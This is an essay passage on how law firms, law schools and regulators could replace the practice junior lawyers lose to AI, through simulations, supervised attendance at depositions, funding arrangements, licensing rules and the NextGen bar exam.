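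A negotiation exercise can give clearer feedback, because its designer can set hidden limits. Suppose a junior represents the buyer in the pump deal. The AI plays the seller's lawyer, with private instructions to accept a condition that the largest customer consents to the sale, but to refuse one that requires consent from all 300 customers. Afterwards, the junior sees these instructions. If she settled for a small price cut and no consent condition, she learns that she could have made the sale conditional on the largest customer's consent.

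Nobody loses a case or a client in a simulation, so a junior may take risks with an AI witness that she would never take with a real one, or simply give up. The sessions can still be hard work, as 82% of the counselors rated their main practice conversation at least moderately demanding mentally. The lack of consequences also lets a junior try the same difficult passage five times, which no real witness would allow. But nobody has tested whether a junior who stays calm with the software will stay calm with an angry witness while the client watches.

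### Going to the real event earlier

Attending real events avoids the problem of realism. In their first months, juniors can accompany a partner to client meetings or depositions, even if they have no task there. Simmons & Simmons' *Legal talent 2.0* (2026) recommends this kind of guided participation in complex work, with senior lawyers explaining the reasons for their decisions. The firm compares it to surgical training, in which trainees gradually take on more responsibility through teaching and supervised practice.

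A junior who only watches a deposition could learn very little, like the apprentice butchers who worked in a separate room. To prevent this, she could write down beforehand, for example, which three topics she would press a refrigeration engineer on and what she expects him to answer. During the deposition, she notes each point where the partner departs from the outline. Afterwards, she and the partner spend 20 minutes discussing her predictions. If she listed a cracked valve and the partner never asked about it, she may learn that he was saving the contradiction for trial.

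This method has the least direct evidence of the five. Theories of apprenticeship and lawyers' own accounts support it, but no trial seems to have compared juniors who attended more events with those who attended fewer. It also takes a lot of the junior's time, since a seven-hour deposition may contain only a few moments worth discussing. The chair of Lowenstein Sandler, writing for Bloomberg Government, expects AI to let juniors take on higher-value work sooner, but only if they keep questioning its output and supervisors explain how each matter is structured.

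The main risk of training juniors at depositions is that a beginner's mistake harms the client. Juniors can watch with almost no risk, but if one is questioning an engineer and forgets to ask about a relevant test, the firm may not get another chance before trial. Firms should therefore increase a junior's responsibility in steps. She could first question a witness about his education and job history, with a senior lawyer beside her who can add questions before the day ends. She might then question a minor witness alone, and later take the lead in a small or pro bono case. The client should know about the arrangement and agree to it.

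### What other firms and schools are doing

Many of the best-known programs teach AI skills more directly than they teach the judgment that routine work used to build. Ropes & Gray's TrAIlblazers program lets first-year associates spend 20% of their billable time, or about 400 hours, learning AI tools (Ropes & Gray, *How AI Is Changing Law Firm Training Strategies*, 2025). The program includes training, simulations and experiments, and associates share the uses they discover (Ropes & Gray, *Jane Rogers and Amy Ross Discuss Launch of TrAIlblazers*, 2025). In a related competition, 25 teams of summer associates and first-years built AI tools for real legal tasks, and the firm counted the time as billable (Ropes & Gray, 2026). A small part of those 400 hours would be enough for several exercises like the 200-document one.

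The British firm VWV has 26 trainees working on similar projects. Legal Futures' *Law firm uses trainees to find problems and solve them with AI* reports five proofs of concept and 48 further ideas, but these counts don't measure what the trainees learned. The University of Chicago Law School's *UChicago Law Course Prepares Students for Lawyering in the Age of AI* describes an elective, offered since 2024, that teaches students to use generative AI responsibly and understand its limits.

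Kennedys, an international law firm, and Spellbook, which sells AI drafting software, announced a program that aims more directly to replace the lost practice. It combines simulated scenarios and AI-assisted drafting with structured feedback meant to resemble a senior colleague's coaching. Kennedys planned to start in its US and UK offices and share what it learned with the profession. The announcement includes no results.

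None of these firms or schools seems to have published a comparison of what participants could do unaided before and after the exercises. A large firm could make one without denying anyone training. It could randomly assign half its first-years to do the exercises in the fall and the other half in the spring, and give everyone the same unaided tests in September and January. Louie and colleagues calculated that 94 people, tested before and after, would be enough to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. The January test should include new documents and a witness played by an actor, so that juniors who have only learned how the software behaves gain no advantage.

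## Who would provide, pay for and require the new training

An hour of exercises brings in no fee. The firm still pays the junior associate's salary for that hour, and if a partner spends it explaining a memo to her, the firm may lose an hour of the partner's billing too. Law schools, clients, the wider profession or the juniors themselves could take over part of this cost, and licensing rules could make practical training compulsory. Each arrangement would also benefit people who don't pay for it:

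| Arrangement | Who gains | Who could free-ride | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hours count toward a junior's annual target | Juniors, and the firm if they stay | Firms that hire them later | Adopted by some US firms, mainly for learning AI |
| Firms budget for training as an investment | The same | The same | Proposed |
| Juniors commit to stay longer or repay the cost | Firms that train | Firms that hold people to the contract but teach them little | Only discussed |
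| Lower starting pay | Firms, and graduates who would otherwise not get a job | Firms that cut pay without teaching more | Only discussed, while pay rises |
| More supervised practice in law school | Students, employers and clinic clients | Employers, who get better-trained graduates for nothing | Adopted in part |
| Clients pay for training places | The firm and its future clients | Other clients of the same lawyers | Only discussed |
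| A levy on employers | Firms that train | Employers too small to pay it | Adopted in the UK for apprenticeships |
| A residency like that of doctors | Graduates and the public | Firms that hire residents but never host any | Small versions adopted |

### What one junior costs a firm

In Slaw's *The Hidden Economics of Law Firm Student Recruitment*, Susan Van Dyke, who develops strategic plans for law firms, added up what student recruitment cost one moderate-sized firm. She counted the hours lawyers spent on committee meetings, receptions, interviews and debriefs, valued them at what the firm could have billed, and added direct expenses. The total was more than $500,000 a year, excluding salaries, orientation and all the time lawyers spent teaching.

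Van Dyke does not say how many students the firm hired. If it hired ten a year, recruiting cost $50,000 per student, and if only half of them stayed, recruiting cost $100,000 per lawyer kept.

The table adds up the cost of a year of new training for a hypothetical first-year associate at a US firm. She spends 200 hours doing exercises and attending events, and senior lawyers spend 40 hours with her. Her time brings in $514 an hour, which is her $600 rate multiplied by the average realization rate, and the senior lawyers bill $1,200 an hour. The table leaves out her salary because the firm pays it with or without the training.

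| Cost to the firm | If she could have billed the 200 hours | If she had no other work |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Her 200 hours | $103,000 | $0 |
| Senior lawyers' 40 hours | $48,000 | $48,000 |
| Total | $201,000 | $98,000 |

The firm already pays for recruiting, so the new training costs it an additional $48,000 to $151,000. The higher figure is about 16% of the $924,000 that an associate with 1,800 billable hours brings in. Training costs much less if AI has already left the associate without enough work. But the firm then also earns less from her and may prefer to hire fewer people.

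The senior lawyers' time may also cost less than $48,000. Runyon (2026), in *How AI is hollowing out the legal profession's judgment pipeline*, cites a Thomson Reuters forecast that AI will save lawyers five hours a week, or about 240 hours in a 48-week year. A partner could train one junior in a sixth of that time. The firm would lose money only if clients would otherwise have paid for the hours spent on training.

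Some improvements cost almost nothing. In Slaw's *The Hidden Economics of Delegation to Law Students* (2026), Van Dyke blames many write-downs on vague instructions. Students who don't know how long a memo should take, or who will read it, often spend too long on it because they fear disappointing the lawyer who assigned it. She estimates that five or ten more minutes of explanation can save far more time later. If ten minutes of a partner's time, worth $200, stops a junior from spending six hours on a two-hour memo, the firm avoids writing off $2,400 of the junior's time.

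Firms know they have a problem. Van Dyke asked 20 of them about their biggest challenges with students, and 54% named providing adequate training and mentorship, while 46% struggled to get real value from students' work. (These percentages fit 13 answers better than 20, so the survey is very small.)

### Credit for training hours

Most large US firms expect each associate to bill a certain number of hours a year, and bonuses often depend on meeting that target. An associate who spends 200 hours on training exercises has to make up those hours in the evenings unless the firm counts them toward her target.

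The 400 hours that Ropes & Gray credits for learning AI count toward a 1,900-hour requirement, according to Above the Law's *The Grace to Dabble* (2025). Clients don't pay for these hours, so if a first-year could otherwise have billed all 400 at the rate in the example, the firm gives up about $205,000 per person. Holtzman Vogel, another US firm, credits up to 100 hours a year for associates in their first three years. Its program includes supervised case simulations as well as AI courses, so associates can use some of the credit to practice legal work.

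Even if juniors receive credit for training, a partner who teaches instead of billing may still earn less. Bloomberg Government reports that mentoring loses out whenever it competes with work that firms track, credit and pay for. Van Dyke therefore recommends in Slaw that firms pay and recognize the lawyers who coach juniors. A firm could credit a partner with 40 hours for each junior, but it should check that the teaching took place, for example by asking the junior for the marked-up drafts.

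Simmons & Simmons went further in September 2026, saying that firms may not be able to recover all of the cost of developing lawyers through client work and may need to treat some of it as a strategic investment, similar to research and development. It did not announce a budget. This is still a useful change of attitude, because a firm that expects each training hour to pay for itself within the year will cut training first when business slows. But an associate can take her training to a rival, whereas a company usually owns what its researchers invent.

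### Longer commitments and lower pay

A firm could reduce the risk by asking associates to commit to staying. For example, a new associate might agree to repay $150,000 if she leaves in her first year, $100,000 in her second and $50,000 in her third. If a rival hires her after 18 months and pays the $100,000 for her, the first firm gets most of its money back and the rival no longer benefits from the training for free.

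US firms have little room to bind the associates they train. The model ethics rules that most states follow bar employment agreements that restrict a lawyer's right to practice after she leaves, so a firm can't simply forbid her to join a competitor. Terms that require her to repay training costs if she leaves are less clearly prohibited, but California has restricted them for contracts signed since January 2026. They can also trap people in bad jobs. A firm with a $150,000 claim against an associate has less reason to teach her well, and she would have to prove that her training was worth less than that.

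If starting pay were lower, juniors would be paying for their own training, as Becker's theory predicts. To cover the senior lawyers' 40 hours, a firm would have to cut a $225,000 salary by 21%, to $177,000. That is still far more than most new lawyers earn, but many graduates have large student loans, and the best students would go to firms that had not cut pay. Firms could not agree to cut pay together, because US antitrust law prohibits employers from fixing wages.

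Pay is moving in the opposite direction. First-year associates at Susman Godfrey and other top firms averaged $345,000 in salary and bonuses in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Susman Godfrey Jumps Off Speedy Law School Recruiting Track* (2026). LawFuel's *BigLaw's $50K Public Interest Stipend War* (2026) reports that at least 15 of the 100 largest US firms offer first-year law students up to $50,000, officially to support public service work but mainly to recruit them. That amount would pay for about 42 hours of a partner's teaching. These firms can evidently afford to train juniors, but students can compare stipends much more easily than teaching.

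### What law schools could add

A course on AI is the cheapest thing a law school can add, since one teacher can reach a whole class, and employers benefit without paying. In 2025 Case Western Reserve University's law school began requiring first-year students to earn a certificate in legal AI, while many other schools offer electives. But a student can learn to use a drafting tool without learning to judge the draft. Runyon describes a warning from two researchers, Bruna Damiana Heinsfeld and Hidenori Tanaka, that academic institutions often adopt AI more out of competitive anxiety than because they believe it helps students learn.

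Clinics come closer to the practice juniors are losing. Students in a clinic represent real clients, usually people who can't afford a lawyer, and are supervised by a licensed teacher. Court rules allow this before the students qualify. The American Bar Association, which accredits most US law schools, adopted a rule in 2014 requiring every student to take at least six credits of practical courses, out of a minimum of 83 for the degree. Simulations count toward the six, so a student can graduate without meeting a client. In 2024 the association's accrediting council proposed raising the requirement to 12 credits, with at least three in a clinic or a work placement.

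Schools can offer more than the minimum, but clinics are expensive because each teacher can supervise only a few students. Suppose a teacher costs the school $160,000 a year. If she supervises eight clinic students each semester, the cost is $10,000 per student. If she teaches four lecture courses a year of 80 students each, the cost falls to $500 per student per course. Even if the clinic carries twice as many credits as a lecture course, each credit costs ten times as much. Students would pay much of the cost through tuition, although the firms that hire them would share the benefit.

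Work placements shift some of the teaching to employers. Northeastern University's law school in Boston alternates classes with full-time placements, and Runyon reports that every student gets nearly a year of work experience before graduating. A graduate with that experience may be better than AI at some tasks on her first day at a firm, which would make her more profitable to train. But placements take up supervisors' time, as the first year of practice does. If AI has taken over the tasks that employers used to give beginners, students on placements will have the same trouble finding useful work as new lawyers.

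### Clients, levies and residencies

A company that relies on a few law firms has an interest in their future lawyers. It could pay a fixed sum for a junior to work on its matters and attend its meetings, instead of paying for her by the hour. The company would know what the training costs, and she would learn its business. But she could later use what she learned to advise a competitor, and a client that refuses to contribute could still hire her once she is trained. Since many clients already refuse to pay for first-year lawyers, voluntary funding will probably be limited to a few close relationships.

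The cost of training would be small for large firms as a group. At $151,000 each, training all 6,588 graduates whom the largest US firms hired from the class of 2025 would cost about $1 billion. The 100 highest-earning US firms had revenues of more than $150 billion in 2024. A levy of less than 1% of revenue could pay for the training, and firms that hired lawyers from their rivals would still have to pay it.

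The United Kingdom has had a levy of this kind since 2017, though not just for lawyers. Large employers pay 0.5% of their wage bill, less an allowance of £15,000, into a fund for apprenticeships. A firm with a wage bill of £100 million pays £485,000 a year, and loses the money if it doesn't spend it on apprentices in time. A firm can use the money to train solicitors. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Our apprenticeships*, the firm's solicitor apprentices work four days a week and study on the fifth.

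The levy has two weaknesses as a model. It pays for courses and assessment but not for wages or a supervisor's time, which are the larger costs in the example above. Also, since January 2026 the government has stopped using it to fund most new apprentices aged 22 or over at the level solicitors need, which excludes most university graduates. A levy for junior associates would have to pay for supervision, and somebody would have to check that the associates actually received it.

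Doctors' training combines public money with a legal requirement. American medical graduates spend at least three years as residents, treating patients under supervision for much less pay than fully trained doctors receive. Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, pays teaching hospitals part of the cost. A national system matches graduates with hospitals, and Congress protected it from antitrust claims in 2004, so hospitals can coordinate in ways that law firms can't.

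Some lawyers compare legal training with medical training. Gupta writes that Canada has no residency program for lawyers and that "the firm is the teaching hospital." Julian Taylor said in Solicitors Journal's *SJ Interview Julian Taylor* that junior doctors make life-and-death decisions early on, while law firms have sometimes protected their juniors too much.

Governments support medical residencies because hospitals need the residents and the public needs doctors. Public money is harder to justify for training lawyers who will advise on company purchases. The case is stronger for residencies in legal aid offices and small firms, where many people need help they can't afford and employers can least afford to train. Large firms could benefit by hiring the residents afterwards, so it would be fair to ask them to contribute.

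### What licensing rules require now

In England and Wales, aspiring solicitors can complete their two years of qualifying work experience at up to four organizations, in paid or voluntary work, according to the Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Employers and qualifying work experience*. The work must involve real legal services and give them the chance to develop at least two of the competences expected of a solicitor. Work as a paralegal or in a law clinic can count.

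A solicitor or the firm's compliance officer confirms how long the candidate worked, that the work was of the right kind, and whether any concerns arose about her character. According to the SRA's *Solicitors and Compliance Officers for Legal Practice (COLPs) confirming qualifying work experience*, this person does not judge the quality of the firm's training or her work, and need not have supervised her directly. The SRA tests competence separately, through the Solicitors Qualifying Examination.

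A trainee who spent two years checking AI summaries could therefore meet the requirement, provided the work was for real clients and involved two competences. A placement consisting only of exercises would not count, even if it taught her more, because the SRA excludes simulated work. A trainee in an ordinary job could presumably still do some exercises. Solicitor News reports that 87% of candidates were satisfied with their work experience and 78% were positive about their supervision, but candidates may not know what better training would have taught them.

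About 4,000 students graduate from Canada's law schools each year, according to Gupta, and most need a lawyer to take them on for articling before they can qualify. Firms don't have to train them, so if AI makes juniors less useful and firms offer fewer places, some graduates will be unable to qualify. The same could happen in England and Wales, although the wider choice of workplaces there makes it less likely.

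Ontario has had a partial solution since 2014, when it began letting candidates replace articling with four months of simulated practice followed by a four-month work placement. This option prevents a shortage of articling places at firms from shutting people out, but candidates pay for it, rather than the employers who later hire them. When the program began, the province's law society spread its cost over the fees of all candidates, including those who were articling.

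Most US states require no supervised practice, but Delaware requires a clerkship under a local lawyer. Since 2024, Oregon has offered graduates an alternative to the bar exam: they do 675 hours of supervised legal work and submit a portfolio that bar examiners grade. In New Hampshire, students in the Daniel Webster Scholar program, which a law school developed with the state's supreme court, can show they are ready to practice through supervised practical work instead of taking the usual two-day exam.

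Oregon's approach fits the problem better than the English one in one respect, because examiners assess the quality of a candidate's work as well as the time spent on it. They would still need to know how much of each document AI wrote. Both American programs are voluntary, so they help graduates who want supervised practice but don't require any employer to provide it.

### The NextGen bar exam

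Most American graduates still have to pass a bar exam, and a new one is replacing the old. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes the exams most states use, designed the NextGen exam to test practical skills and legal knowledge in equal measure, with less memorization, according to Gayle and Acosta (2026). NCBE's *NextGen UBE Content Scope* lists eight legal subjects, including contracts and evidence, and seven skills:

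- legal research
- legal writing
- spotting and analyzing issues
- investigating and evaluating facts
- counseling and advising clients
- negotiating and resolving disputes
- managing client relationships

Some exam tasks give candidates the law they need. Until at least February 2028, for example, every exam will include a trusts and estates task that comes with legal materials, according to NCBE's *About the NextGen UBE*. A candidate who has never studied the subject has to work out from those materials what the law requires and apply it. The task resembles a junior's research memo and tests the ability to work through new sources alone, which the Minnesota trial did not measure.

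In July 2026, 2,640 people took the first NextGen bar exam, according to NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026). That month, 44,472 people took the multiple-choice part of the old exam, which 44 jurisdictions still used (NCBE, 2026). Fewer than 6% of candidates therefore took the new exam, but 50 jurisdictions plan to introduce it by July 2028 (NCBE, 2026).

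Washington State had to cancel its first attempt at giving the exam because of hardware and configuration problems at the test site. Hill (2026) reports in *NCBE kicks in $50K to Washington bar examinee reimbursement fund* that 171 candidates took a makeup exam in September, and that others could choose admission without an exam. Researchers could later compare how the two groups perform as lawyers, but the candidates chose their group, so the groups may have differed from the start.

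The exam gives schools a reason to teach skills, since students and applicants look at pass rates. A school that used to spend the last semester on memorization may now do better by having students draft, negotiate and work from unfamiliar materials. Students also have a reason to practice these tasks without AI. New associates could then start with stronger skills, at no cost to the firms that hire them.

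The bar exam does much less to change what firms do. Large firms choose most of their recruits long before the exam, and a graduate only needs to pass. Associates take it before or soon after they start work, so a firm can't get better results by training them well. A written exam can test whether someone knows how to advise a client, but not whether she can notice when a witness changes his story after six hours of testimony.

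### Testing whether a lawyer can check AI's work

None of the seven NextGen skills is specifically about checking AI output. England and Wales may require that skill first. In October 2026 the SRA proposed adding AI to its statement of what solicitors must be able to do, on which the qualifying exam is based. Under the proposal, solicitors would have to check the results of AI research against primary sources, and those who supervise others would have to oversee how the people they supervise use technology, according to Legal Futures' *Ethics, AI, wellbeing and supervision to the fore in competence review* (2026).

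Another SRA proposal, made in November, would let candidates retake the exam as often as they like, instead of three times in six years (Rose, 2026, *Less pressure, more resits*). That would help people who work while they study, but it would not improve their training at work. For qualified solicitors, New Law Journal's *Stricter regime on learning on the way?* (2026) describes an SRA plan to require yearly discussions of ethical dilemmas and detailed notes on what each solicitor needed to learn and how. Such notes are easy to inspect, but even excellent notes don't prove that the solicitor learned anything.

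Legal Futures' *Competence in an AI world* (2026) points out that neither the SRA nor the regulator of barristers offers a practical way to assess whether a lawyer oversees AI work effectively. A regulator could start by giving every candidate the same exercise in finding planted errors. The score would be much harder to fake than a training diary, and firms would have a reason to teach the skill if trainees needed it to qualify. But candidates would soon learn which kinds of error examiners tend to plant, so the regulator would have to keep collecting new ones from real cases.
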